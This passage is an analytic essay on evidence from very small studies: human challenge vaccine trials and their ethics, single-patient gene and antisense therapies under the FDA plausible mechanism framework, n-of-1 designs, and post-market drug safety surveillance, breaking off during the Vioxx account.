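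Prompt treatment also makes the results harder to interpret. Götz, Luga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symptoms and adverse events in controlled human infection models* that it reduces the severity of the illness researchers are trying to measure. Many challenge trials therefore count infections or mild symptoms, which are surrogate endpoints if the vaccine is meant to prevent deaths.

### Why so few volunteers are enough

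In an ordinary vaccine trial, most participants are never exposed to the microbe, so they provide little information about whether the vaccine works. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula, with the same 5% error rate and 90% power, to a vaccine that prevents 70% of infections.

| Share of the control arm who become infected | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 60%, as in a challenge trial | 24 |
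| 10% | 260 |
| 1%, as in a typical field trial | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 28,000 |

A trial of this size can easily miss the effect of a weaker vaccine. If a vaccine prevents only 30% of infections, a challenge trial with 24 people per arm has about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. It would need about 157 people per arm for the usual 90% chance. The table also leaves out the volunteers and months that researchers need to establish the dose of the microbe, though they can then use that dose to test one vaccine after another.

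### The British COVID-19 study

In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (March 31, 2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines with challenge trials. They expected this to make a vaccine available several months sooner. About 100 volunteers might be enough to show whether a vaccine worked. A field study would then give the vaccine to at least 3,000 people, including older and sicker ones, mainly to look for short-term side effects.

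The British government commissioned a COVID-19 study led by Imperial College London. *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report, calls it the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic. Its purpose was to find a safe dose and observe the infection, not to test a vaccine. From March 2021, staff put the lowest dose of virus they could measure in a cell culture into the noses of 36 volunteers. Two turned out to have caught the virus before the experiment. Of the other 34, 18 (53%) became infected. One of the 18 had no symptoms, the rest had mild illness, and nobody needed oxygen or hospital treatment.

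In a study by Trender and colleagues, volunteers took 11 computerized tests of memory, reaction time and reasoning before exposure and for a year afterwards. Relative to their earlier scores, those who became infected did about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the others, and the gap was still there after a year. None of the infected volunteers reported noticing a problem, though nobody asked about memory specifically. The groups had 18 and 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a survey of 112,964 adults in England had found a similar one.

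The study came too late to speed up the first vaccines. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine reported success in November 2020, almost four months before the first British volunteer received the virus. The challenge results appeared as a preprint on February 1, 2022 (Williams, The Scientist). Preparing the study had taken about a year, far longer than the Pfizer trial took to collect its cases. In a pandemic, a challenge trial is likely to save time only if researchers have prepared the microbe and the dose in advance, which they can't do for a new virus. The method is more useful for diseases that are rare, seasonal or hard to study in the field.

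Researchers are now doing some of this preparation for familiar viruses. MUSICC, an international project led by Imperial, began looking for volunteers for its second coronavirus challenge study in August 2026 and wants to test vaccines that stop people from catching the virus at all. In September, researchers in Montreal and Halifax started Canada's first influenza challenge study, according to *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026).

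### Vaxchora

Cholera is so rare among American travellers that a field trial of a vaccine for them would be impractical. If one traveller in 100,000 caught it, a trial would need about 2.8 million people per arm. In 2016 the FDA instead based its approval of Vaxchora, a drinkable vaccine made from weakened cholera bacteria, on a challenge trial. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *FDA Approves Vaccine for Protection Against Cholera* describes this as the first time the agency had based an approval on such a trial.

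The trial enrolled 197 Americans aged 18 to 45, and 134 of them later drank live cholera bacteria. The endpoint was at least three litres of diarrhoea, which can kill a person who gets no replacement fluids. Staff provided fluids and antibiotics.

| Group | Volunteers exposed | Reached the endpoint | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 66 | 39 | |
| Vaccine, exposed after 10 days | 35 | 2 | 90% |
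| Vaccine, exposed after 3 months | 33 | 4 | 80% |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-month result is compatible with a true efficacy of about 50% to just over 90%. The trial could not establish that the vaccine was safe for general use, so the company gave it to more than 3,000 people across all its trials. *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports no serious side effects from the vaccine, and slightly more diarrhoea, mostly mild, in vaccinated groups than in unvaccinated ones.

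The volunteers resembled the travellers who would use the vaccine, but not people who live where cholera is common. An earlier version of the vaccine, made from the same strain, had also done well in American challenge trials, but it then failed in a randomized trial of more than 67,000 people in Indonesia. *Cholera*, a review of vaccine research, suggests that so many people there had taken the vaccine that the unvaccinated were partly protected too, which would have hidden its effect. The vaccine also produces weaker immune responses where the disease is common.

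A challenge trial can also make a vaccine look worse than it is. In a 2017 trial at Oxford, a typhoid vaccine prevented 55% of infections under a broad definition that counted any lasting fever or any bacteria in the blood. Under a definition closer to how doctors diagnose typhoid, the figure was 87%. It took a later field trial in Nepal, which found about 82%, to show which estimate was more reliable.

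### Hepatitis C

Nearly 50 million people have hepatitis C, a virus that scars the liver over decades. Modern drugs cure almost everyone who takes them, but they are expensive and don't prevent reinfection. The last field trial of a vaccine enrolled 548 people who injected drugs, ran from 2012 to 2018, and found that the vaccine didn't work. Staff of 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for challenge trials, write in Healthy Debate's *Canada must take the lead on hepatitis C vaccine research* that nobody has started another field trial.

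*The HIT Study* describes a three-stage hepatitis C challenge trial that a team led by Ellie Barnes at Oxford is preparing. First, up to ten infected patients will donate blood, and the team will select virus that is free of other microbes and treatment-resistant mutations. The team then plans to infect about 20 healthy volunteers and cure them with drugs. If that goes well, other researchers could use the virus to test vaccines. Volunteers in those tests would remain infected for less than six months, because about a quarter of people clear the virus without treatment in that time and a vaccine should raise that share. Anyone still infected would then take the drugs. In *Hepatitis C Human Challenge Studies*, 1Day Sooner expects that testing each vaccine will require up to 100 volunteers.

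The first stage received ethical approval in January 2026. ISRCTN's *Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial (HIT)* (2026), the stage's trial registry entry, lists enrolment as starting in June 2026, after two postponements, and ending in June 2027. The first deliberate infections are therefore unlikely before 2027, although 1Day Sooner had expected a study to start recruiting by early 2024.

Liver damage from hepatitis C usually takes decades to develop. The 1Day Sooner staff cite studies of people in Germany and Ireland who caught the virus from contaminated blood products. In those studies, people who cleared the virus within months had no higher risk of cirrhosis or liver cancer. Sudden liver failure is possible but very rare. Even if doctors cure all of the first 20 volunteers, that result alone would not rule out a failure rate as high as 14%, so most of the evidence that volunteers can be cured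 comes from the many patients who have already taken the drugs.

### The safety record

Adams-Phipps and colleagues carried out the broadest review of harm in challenge trials, covering 308 studies and 15,046 volunteers from 1980 to 2021. They found no deaths and 24 volunteers who had a serious adverse event, such as one that needed a hospital stay, caused by the infection or its treatment. Severe symptoms that did not count as serious adverse events were much more common, affecting between 5.6% and 15.8% of volunteers in studies that graded symptoms.

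1Day Sooner funded the review, but the paper acknowledges gaps in its data. Of the 284 studies in the main analysis, 97 gave no data on serious adverse events. In the remaining studies, 23 of 10,016 volunteers, or about 0.2%, had a serious adverse event. None died, but with a group that size, the true risk of death could still be as high as about one in 3,300.

The review also reported no permanent damage, but this finding is less certain. Two volunteers had inflammation of the heart, one after exposure to malaria and the other after exposure to a respiratory virus. A scan of the first still showed a small abnormality after five months, and the review has no information on the second volunteer's outcome.

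An average across such different infections is a poor guide to the risk of any particular one. More than half of the volunteers in the main analysis received a cold or influenza virus. None of the 2,560 cold volunteers with safety data had a serious event, compared with 0.6% in malaria studies and 2.5% in norovirus studies. An ethics committee judging a hepatitis C trial will learn more from data on patients with hepatitis C than from this overall record.

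### May researchers infect healthy people?

Doctors normally expose a person to risk for that person's own benefit, but a challenge volunteer gets little or none. Eyal and colleagues replied that society already accepts such sacrifices from volunteer firefighters and living organ donors. Exposing adults to a danger can be permissible if they understand it and freely agree to it. They proposed testing volunteers' understanding several times and excluding children, who faced less danger from the virus but could not consent as fully.

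The 2020 paper "Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure" argued that the added risk to volunteers would be small, since it did not consider their consent sufficient justification. The volunteers would be young and healthy, with close monitoring and guaranteed care, and the vaccine might protect some of them. New treatments might also arrive before the trial began. Researchers would recruit where the virus was spreading widely, among people likely to catch it anyway.

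An early estimate from Imperial College put the risk of death for people in their twenties infected with Covid-19 at about 0.03%. If 100 such people were infected, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one would die, and health screening should lower that. This risk was small compared with the thousands of deaths each week, so the argument for a trial was strong if it would make a vaccine available sooner, but much weaker if it would not.

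The claim that volunteers would catch the virus anyway is less convincing, because the trial was meant to deliver a vaccine before they caught it. England offered vaccination to all adults in June 2021, while the British study was still exposing volunteers.

The bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues argued in 2020 that COVID-19 challenge trials were unethical for the time being, since doctors knew too little about the disease and had no reliable rescue treatment. One of them, Wilbur Chen, had led the Vaxchora challenge trial, so this was not an objection to the method in general. Supporters could reply that everyone faced the same uncertainty in a pandemic, and that researchers could expose a few people at a time and stop at the first sign of trouble. But that precaution detects only harms that appear quickly. The memory results support Kahn's side to some extent, because nobody could have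 warned volunteers about that effect. His objection is much weaker for hepatitis C trials, where doctors have a cure and decades of experience with the disease.

Payment also raises the worry that poorer people will accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. The British study paid volunteers up to £4,565, based on their time and inconvenience. Olivia Grimwade, Julian Savulescu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers should pay for risk as well. Paying less doesn't make the infection safer, so an ethics committee should decide whether the risk would be acceptable for an unpaid volunteer before it considers the fee.

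A death could also damage public trust in vaccines generally. Kestelyn's *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, a September 2026 study of 242 medical and public health students in Vietnam, found cautious support for challenge trials, but less than for ordinary trials. Students were more willing to take part if they were assured of rescue treatment and long-term compensation for injury, and if they trusted the institutions in charge. People without medical training may well be more wary.

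### What challenge trials cannot show

Young, healthy volunteers are the safest people to infect, but they often need a vaccine least. Older people tend to respond more weakly to vaccines, so a vaccine that protects people at 25 may not protect them at 80. Researchers can compare antibody levels in the two groups, but this relies on antibodies as a surrogate for protection. Eyal and colleagues accepted that protection in a challenge trial might not carry over to natural infection, and wanted health authorities to watch for this as soon as vaccination began.

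A few dozen volunteers are also far too few to reveal a vaccine's rare side effects. Even the proposed safety study would have included only 3,000 people, compared with the roughly 22,000 who received the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in its main trial. A company that replaces phase 3 with a challenge trial therefore keeps a randomized test of whether the vaccine works but loses much of the evidence about its safety, unless it also runs a large safety study.

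Human challenge trials work only for infections that appear soon after exposure and that doctors can control. That rules out rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. It also rules out most of the diseases companies develop drugs for, including Alzheimer's disease and lung scarring, which researchers can't cause in a volunteer and then reverse.

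## Treatments made for a single patient

An individualized therapy is a treatment built for one patient or a few, usually to correct a specific genetic mutation. That is too few patients for even a challenge trial, which needs a few dozen volunteers. Testing the therapy in people without the mutation would reveal only its side effects, because they have nothing for it to correct.

Even a trial open to all patients with the same disease may be impractical. CPS1 deficiency, an inherited liver disorder, affects about one person in 1.3 million. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so roughly three babies a year would be born there with the disorder, often with different mutations. A trial with two arms of 24 patients would take about 17 years to recruit if every family agreed to join.

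Doctors can still test the treatment on the patient's own cells and on animals, study how the disease progresses without treatment, and record what happens to the patient. They also know what causes the disease, which is less certain for the diseases that drugs such as rentosertib target. When a single broken gene causes a disease, repairing it should help if the repair reaches enough cells before the damage becomes permanent.

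### Milasen

Mila Makovec, an American girl, had Batten disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells. By the age of six she was losing her sight, speech and ability to walk. Her form of the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene, but standard tests had found only one. Timothy Yu of Boston Children's Hospital and his colleagues sequenced her whole genome and found the other fault, a stretch of extra DNA inserted in the gene. The extra DNA made her cells assemble the gene's RNA message incorrectly, so they produced a shortened protein.

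Yu's team designed milasen, an antisense oligonucleotide. This strand of 22 chemical letters sticks to the faulty part of the message and helps cells assemble the rest properly. The team used the same chemistry as nusinersen, an approved drug for a muscle-wasting disease, so doctors already knew something about its likely side effects. The researchers tested milasen on Mila's skin cells and checked its toxicity in rats. With the FDA's permission, Mila received her first injection into the spinal fluid in January 2018, about a year after the team first contacted her family.

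Before treatment, Mila's parents counted 15 to 30 seizures a day. Afterwards they counted between none and 20, and the seizures were shorter. Recordings of her brain activity also showed a reduction, and the team reported no serious side effects when it published the case in 2019. But Mila did not regain the abilities she had lost, and she died in February 2021, aged ten.

The recordings make it more likely that milasen reduced her seizures, though seizures vary from month to month. Treatment may have started too late to save her, so her death does not show that the drug failed. Nobody can say whether milasen slowed the disease itself, because there was no comparable untreated child.

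### KJ Muldoon's base-editing therapy

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme that helps turn ammonia, a toxic by-product of digesting protein, into a harmless substance. Within two days he was lethargic and struggling to breathe. About half of babies with the disease die in early infancy, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases*. By the age of five months, KJ was on the waiting list for a liver transplant.

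One of his mutations changed a C in the DNA to a T, which made his cells stop building the enzyme before it was complete. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* describes the treatment, a base editor that changes a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands. A guide RNA led the editor to the A opposite the faulty T. The editor chemically converted the A so that cells read it as a G, and the cells' normal repair then restored the C on the other strand. Doctors used tiny fat particles, which the liver absorbs from the blood, to deliver the guide RNA and the instructions for making the editor.

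Researchers first tested the therapy in cells with KJ's mutation, then in mice with the same mutation, where it edited 42% of liver cells. They also tested it for toxicity in monkeys. Monkeys can reveal a bad reaction to the particles, but they are a poor guide to unintended edits in human DNA. The FDA reviewed the application in one week instead of the usual 30 days. It judged only whether the risk was acceptable for a baby in danger, and it allowed the treatment under expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients receive experimental medicines outside a trial.

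*Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that it took about seven months to get from genetic diagnosis to first dose. KJ received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight at about seven months of age and 0.3 mg per kilogram about a month later. He received a third dose in April 2025 and went home that June.

In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of the medicine that removes excess nitrogen. He caught viral infections without developing dangerous ammonia levels. His liver enzymes rose temporarily, but he had no serious adverse events.

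The treatment probably helped him. The doctors who set his diet and medicine knew he had received it, which could have biased their decisions, but his ammonia level would probably have risen if they had been too optimistic. How much it helped is uncertain. His doctors considered a liver biopsy too risky, so they could not measure how many of his cells had been edited. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether an unintended edit will cause cancer later. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* calls the case a proof of principle and cautions that one patient is not evidence that the approach works in general.

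### The plausible mechanism framework

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary used KJ's case to propose a "plausible mechanism pathway". The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026), gave the details. The proposal and the guidance list the same five elements.

| Element | In KJ's case | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, known biological cause | A mutation that stops production of the enzyme | A new mutation may be harmless, and another one to blame |
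| A therapy aimed at that cause | A base editor that corrects the mutation | It may also change other DNA |
| A well-described course without treatment | About half die in early infancy | Records are few, and care improves |
| Proof that the therapy changed its target | Editing in 42% of mouse liver cells | The share in KJ's own liver is unknown |
| Clinical improvement | More protein, less medicine, no ammonia crises | Some of it might have happened anyway |

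The FDA describes the framework as a way to meet the existing legal standard of substantial evidence of effectiveness. It is not creating a new route to approval, despite the word "pathway" in the article's title. In *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, the law firm McDermott also stresses that the existing standard applies. The agency expects one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, which could include proof that the drug reached its target. Depending on the endpoint, a product could receive ordinary or accelerated approval.

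The main difference from a conventional programme is that the first study in people may also be the pivotal one. The FDA therefore wants developers to name the outcomes in advance and to start recording the patient's condition as soon as they identify the patient, while the drug is still being made. Treatment under the framework would also produce evidence for approval, whereas doctors using expanded access usually aim only to treat the patient.

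The draft lets developers test several guide RNAs in one programme if each repairs the same gene in the same way. After approval, a developer could add a guide for a mutation that no trial participant had, based on laboratory evidence that it edits the right place and an assessment of edits elsewhere in the genome. According to RAPS, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that a disease with 100 mutations in one gene would no longer need 100 trials.

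In October, a second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), described how this would work. According to MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, the developer and the agency would agree on which parts of a treatment may vary. A new guide RNA within those limits would count as a manufacturing change, and the developer could often add it without another trial. Each combination of guide and editor would still need its own tests for unintended edits, and changes beyond the limits would need further approval.

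Researchers would therefore test the general method in patients and most of the individual treatments in laboratories. This is reasonable if laboratory results reliably predict what happens in patients, but MichBio notes that the draft doesn't establish that they do.

### Critics and the framework's present status

The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch supports the basic idea but worries that the FDA will extend it to diseases with enough patients for a proper trial. She cites Sarepta, the company behind Exondys 51, as a warning. Sarepta has four approved drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, all with a plausible mechanism, but she told the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society that none had shown a clinical benefit in trials. The cause of Duchenne is well known, but knowing it is not enough if a drug barely corrects it.

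Lynch also objected that the FDA had announced a major policy in a journal article, without first inviting public comment, and had not said whether a therapy needed all five elements. The February draft addressed part of these objections. In it, the FDA asks developers to justify why a randomized trial is infeasible and to show that the mutation is unique to the patient or patients. But the FDA had said in the November article that the pathway would also be open to some common diseases. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Lynch and Steven Joffe note that Tracy Beth Høeg, director of the FDA's drug centre, also said the agency would not limit the framework to ultra-rare diseases.

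The draft's narrower scope is easier to defend, because a disease with many mutations can still have enough patients for a trial with a control arm. If a disease has 150 mutations and a few thousand patients, a developer can randomize patients with different mutations to the shared method or to usual care.

Some researchers wanted to know more about manufacturing requirements, data sharing and what would persuade companies to invest, according to The Scientist. A product for one child has almost no market, so investors may care more about the prospect of a single licence covering many mutations than about a shorter trial.

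Comments on the February draft closed in April 2026, but MichBio's *FDA's Rare Disease Framework* still described it as a draft on October 30. Comments on the October draft closed on November 27. No approved product appears to have relied on the framework yet. KJ's therapy is not an approved product, since treatment under expanded access does not count as approval.

On October 14, 2026, the FDA also announced the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which covers rare diseases generally. The agency had rejected or delayed at least eight rare-disease drugs in about a year, and developers had complained that it promised flexibility but applied it inconsistently. The initiative has six priorities: clearer expectations about evidence, earlier involvement of patients, more outside expertise, consistent reviews, manufacturing checks that match the risk, and trial designs suited to small populations.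 It is a process for writing new rules and does not yet change what a developer must prove. The agency is accepting comments until December 11.

### The British approach

British law already allows a doctor to order an unlicensed medicine when no licensed product meets a patient's needs. The doctor takes responsibility for its use, and the manufacturer needs a licence to make such products, but the regulator does not assess whether the medicine works. This route can be quick for one child. But unless doctors collect the results in a common form, those treating the next patient will learn little from each treatment.

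The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried to close that gap through the Rare Therapies Launch Pad, a pilot programme for individualized drugs. Its partners include Genomics England, which sequences patients' DNA for the health service, and a foundation that Mila's mother started. In November 2025 the MHRA outlined plans for separate rules for rare-disease therapies, under which one authorization might cover both the first trial and later supply.

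The American framework is meant to use results from the first few patients as evidence for licensing a product, while Britain's existing rule mainly gives individual patients access to treatment. Britain has one advantage in collecting evidence, because a single health service treats most patients and could require doctors to report every case.

### Switching treatment on and off

For some treatments, one patient can serve as both the treatment group and the control group. In this kind of trial, often called an n-of-1 trial, doctors divide the time into pairs of periods. The patient takes the drug in one period of each pair and a placebo in the other, in random order and double-blind. A gap between periods lets the previous dose wear off.

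If the drug does nothing, each drug period has an even chance of being better than its paired placebo period. The chance that the patient does better on the drug in all six pairs is then (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, which is below the usual 2.5% limit. The result applies only to this patient, but when a drug is made for one person, doctors need to know whether it works for that person.

The method needs a stable disease and a drug whose effects start and stop quickly. A pill for muscle cramps could qualify. Milasen would be hard to test this way because drugs of its type persist in the nervous system for months, and a child with Batten disease could lose abilities for good during a placebo period. KJ's doctors could not have tested his edit this way because it is permanent.

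Random assignment is possible for a permanent treatment if chance decides when it starts. Suppose doctors prepare a therapy and randomly draw its starting week from 40 possible weeks. They measure how much the patient changed after the real starting week, then make the same comparison for each of the other 39. If the treatment does nothing, the real week has a 1 in 40 chance of showing the largest improvement. A trial with several patients could use fewer possible weeks for each. This design would suit a slowly progressing disease, but keeping KJ waiting for months while ammonia threatened his brain would have been indefensible.

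### Comparing the patient with the untreated course

When doctors can't randomize at all, they have to compare the patient's outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The FDA would accept this comparison if the improvement were dramatic, happened soon after treatment and were unlikely to occur on its own. For example, it is strong evidence if a child recovers an ability that no untreated child has ever recovered. For a slower or more variable disease, the agency wants detailed records of untreated patients.

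External controls have the same problems here as in larger trials, and the patient's age at treatment can also distort the comparison. Suppose that of 100 untreated babies, 40 die before seven months and ten die later. Half of the 100 survive, but of the 60 still alive at seven months, 50 survive, or 83%. Comparing a baby treated at seven months with all untreated newborns would credit the therapy with much of that difference. The right comparison is with untreated babies who also reached seven months in a similar condition.

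Prasad and Makary wrote that the data must also be strong enough to rule out, as an explanation, the natural improvement that often follows a patient's worst spell. A long record from before treatment helps, which is a good reason to start observing the patient while the drug is still being made.

### From one patient to thirty

Yu and others, including KJ's doctors, have proposed that every developer using the framework send its manufacturing data and patient results to a central database. Therapies for different patients can share most of their parts. *CRISPR Technology* describes a platform in which the fat particles and the editor's instructions stay the same and only the guide RNA changes.

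Suppose that half of comparable untreated patients would go a year without a dangerous ammonia crisis, and that the therapy raises this to 90%. The table shows typical results as the number of treated patients grows. The last two columns assume that no patient has had a serious side effect and that every patient faces the same risk.

| Patients treated | Patients without a crisis | Chance of doing this well if the therapy is useless | Highest serious-harm rate still plausible | Chance of having seen a harm that strikes 1 in 100 |
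|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% | 1% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 27 | 1 in 240,000 | 10% | 26% |

One success is weak evidence that a therapy works, but ten patients are enough for a fairly convincing result, and with 30, chance is no longer a serious explanation. This assumes that 50% of untreated patients would avoid a crisis. If better care has raised that share to 75%, a useless therapy would have about a 4% chance of matching the result in 30 patients. The database must also include every patient treated. If doctors reported only their successes, a useless therapy given to 60 patients would produce about 30 successes and no recorded failures.

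Evidence about safety grows much more slowly. A harm that affects one patient in 100 would probably not appear among even 30 patients, and a late harm such as cancer would appear only in long-term follow-up. Some harms also resemble the effects of the disease. If a treated child develops slowly, doctors may blame earlier damage from ammonia when the gene editor is the cause.

Pooling data across these treatments works best for detecting harms that come from features the drugs share. Yu's group designed another antisense drug, valeriasen, for a severe genetic epilepsy. The first two children who received it had fewer seizures, but both developed a dangerous build-up of fluid in the brain, and one died. The second case made coincidence much less likely, and both cases are a warning for other drugs with similar chemistry.

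A harm caused by one guide RNA may never recur, because only one patient received that guide. The average also hides differences in benefit. Three failures among 30 patients might be bad luck, or three of the guides might not work. With one patient per guide, researchers can't tell which from the clinical results alone.

### When software predicts the edit's effects

The patient's mutation determined the target for both milasen and KJ's therapy, and laboratory tests guided the choice of molecule, so neither was an AI-designed drug in the sense that rentosertib is. But machine-learning models can now estimate whether an unfamiliar mutation causes disease, which guide RNA will edit it efficiently, and whether the editor will also change neighbouring letters. Other software searches the genome's three billion letters for sites similar to the target, where the editor might act by mistake.

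An ordinary trial has a good chance of exposing a wrong prediction about safety because hundreds of people receive the same drug. If a drug causes liver failure in 10% of patients, a trial that gives it to 300 people will see about 30 cases. If 300 patients each receive a different guide instead, and the software misses a dangerous site for three of them, a 10% risk of liver failure in each of those three gives an expected 0.3 cases. Far fewer people are harmed, but the error will probably go undetected and the software may repeat it for later patients, so safety depends more on the software's predictions than it would with an ordinary trial.

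In its February draft, the FDA still asks developers of gene-editing treatments to look for unintended edits in human cells with sensitive DNA sequencing. It is less strict about antisense drugs, whose developers may assess unintended binding with computer methods, laboratory methods or both. The FDA also tells developers to use predictions of unintended effects when planning safety monitoring, so doctors might not look for a harm that the predictions missed. A laboratory that tests only the sites listed by the software will miss unintended effects elsewhere. Regulators could require a laboratory search of the whole genome that does not start from that list.

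Relying on AI is riskiest when it also identifies the cause of the disease. If a model wrongly identifies a mutation that no other patient has as the cause, a gene editor could correct it perfectly without helping the patient. Laboratories can often test the claim by correcting the mutation in the patient's cells and checking whether this restores the missing enzyme's function. This is much harder when the gene acts mainly in the developing brain.

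Laboratories can check predictions about edits in weeks, unlike predictions about a drug's benefit. An independent laboratory could test an AI system on several hundred guides before doctors relied on it for a patient, and the results would partly make up for the lack of a patient population. Such tests can show where the editor changes DNA in the cells tested, but not what an unexpected change will do to a child over the following decades.

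## Monitoring medicines after approval

Most trials behind FDA approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to Fortune (2017), so rare and late harms often appear only after a drug goes on sale. Some reformers would approve drugs earlier and rely more on post-market surveillance. The safety of that approach depends on which harms surveillance can find.

### The rule of three

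Suppose n patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Patients on the drug, with no cases | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

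A drug that caused no liver failure in 3,000 trial patients could still cause it in as many as 2,000 of the two million people who go on to use it. By the same arithmetic, a trial needs about 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

A trial can record a drug's harms without showing that the drug caused them. Suppose a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%, or one extra heart attack a year for every 200 users. A one-year trial with 3,000 people per arm would record about 45 heart attacks in the drug arm and 30 in the control arm, a difference that could easily be chance. By the earlier sample-size formula, the trial would need about 10,400 people per arm to detect the difference reliably.

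### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest form of surveillance relies on people reporting suspected side effects. Patients, doctors and manufacturers send the FDA more than two million reports a year (Medical Xpress, 2022). That is too many to investigate individually, so analysts use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

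| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 10,000 | 1,990,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

(20 / 980) / (10,000 / 1,990,000) = 4.1

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 6.3. Analysts often treat a result as a signal when there are at least three reports and the whole interval lies above 1, so this drug would deserve further investigation.

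The ratio doesn't measure risk, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Twenty reports could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million. Doctors also report only a small fraction of side effects. This wouldn't change the ratio if they underreported all drugs and side effects equally, but they rarely do. A news story about liver failure might triple reports of it, which would raise the ratio to 12 even though the drug hadn't changed. If patients instead sent in 3,000 reports of a harmless rash, the ratio would fall to 1.0 and the signal would disappear.

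The patients' illnesses can create false signals too. In *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 294 signals in 10,963 reports about denosumab, a drug that protects the bones of cancer patients. Many people with cancer become seriously ill whatever they take. *Safety of Janus kinase inhibitors in rheumatoid arthritis* notes that reports may also leave out details needed to judge the cause, such as how long the patient had used the drug and which other medicines they took. The 2026 editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends repeating such analyses in Japanese, European or World Health Organization databases, where reporting habits differ.

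This crude system can detect a distinctive harm quickly. In August 1998 the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had developed a blockage in which part of the bowel slides into itself, compared with one of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 officials had received 15 reports of the blockage and recommended suspending vaccination. Doctors suspected the vaccine because the condition is rare and usually appeared within two weeks of a dose. Later studies put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000.

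Most signals take longer to settle and end in a change to the label. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. Of the 413 that the agency had resolved, 78% led to some action. But among the 57 resolved signals from 2014–15 with relevant published studies, those studies supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. The agency may have had evidence it didn't publish, or acted on weak evidence. An unnecessary warning can also harm patients by scaring them away from a drug they need.

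### Searching health records

An active system checks health data for signs of harm whether or not anyone suspects the drug. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and medical records held by many organizations. The agency sends each organization the same query, for example to count heart attacks among people who started either of two painkillers. Each organization runs the query on its own data and returns a summary. The Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) describes Sentinel as one of the world's largest databases of its kind.

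Sentinel can estimate rates because it counts users as well as cases, and it doesn't depend on doctors to file reports. It can still miss people who never seek care, and billing codes can be wrong. Records take months to arrive and become final. A standard query then takes weeks or months, and a study designed for one question can take more than a year.

With so many patients, the main problem is usually bias rather than chance, because doctors choose who gets each drug. Suppose a new painkiller has no effect on the heart, but doctors prefer it for patients with heart disease. These patients have a 3% yearly risk of a heart attack, and everyone else has a 1% risk. If 40% of the new drug's users have heart disease, compared with 20% of the old drug's users, the yearly rates will be 1.8% and 1.4%, and the new drug will look 29% more dangerous. As with external control arms, more records won't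 fix this bias, and statisticians can correct only for differences that the records show.

Sentinel has so far contributed less to public decisions than its size suggests. In the sample of signals from 2014–15, *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* found relevant Sentinel assessments for only four resolved cases, and none of those assessments supported the FDA's action.

### Registries and required studies

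The FDA can also order a company to study a particular risk after approval. The company may run another trial or set up a registry, which follows a defined group of patients or collects cases of one disease. Investigators can plan what a registry measures, so they can use it to answer questions that they couldn't answer from routine records. But a registry can take many years. After animal tests suggested that the diabetes drug Victoza might cause thyroid cancer, the FDA ordered a 15-year registry of cases (The Rheumatologist).

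*Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 required studies that had no comparison group. These studies therefore could not show how many patients would have become ill even without taking the medicine.

### Vioxx

Merck developed rofecoxib (Vioxx) to relieve arthritis pain with less stomach bleeding than older painkillers cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

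Merck had already begun a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. By March 2000, Merck knew that rofecoxib had halved serious stomach problems. But 20 patients taking it had had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

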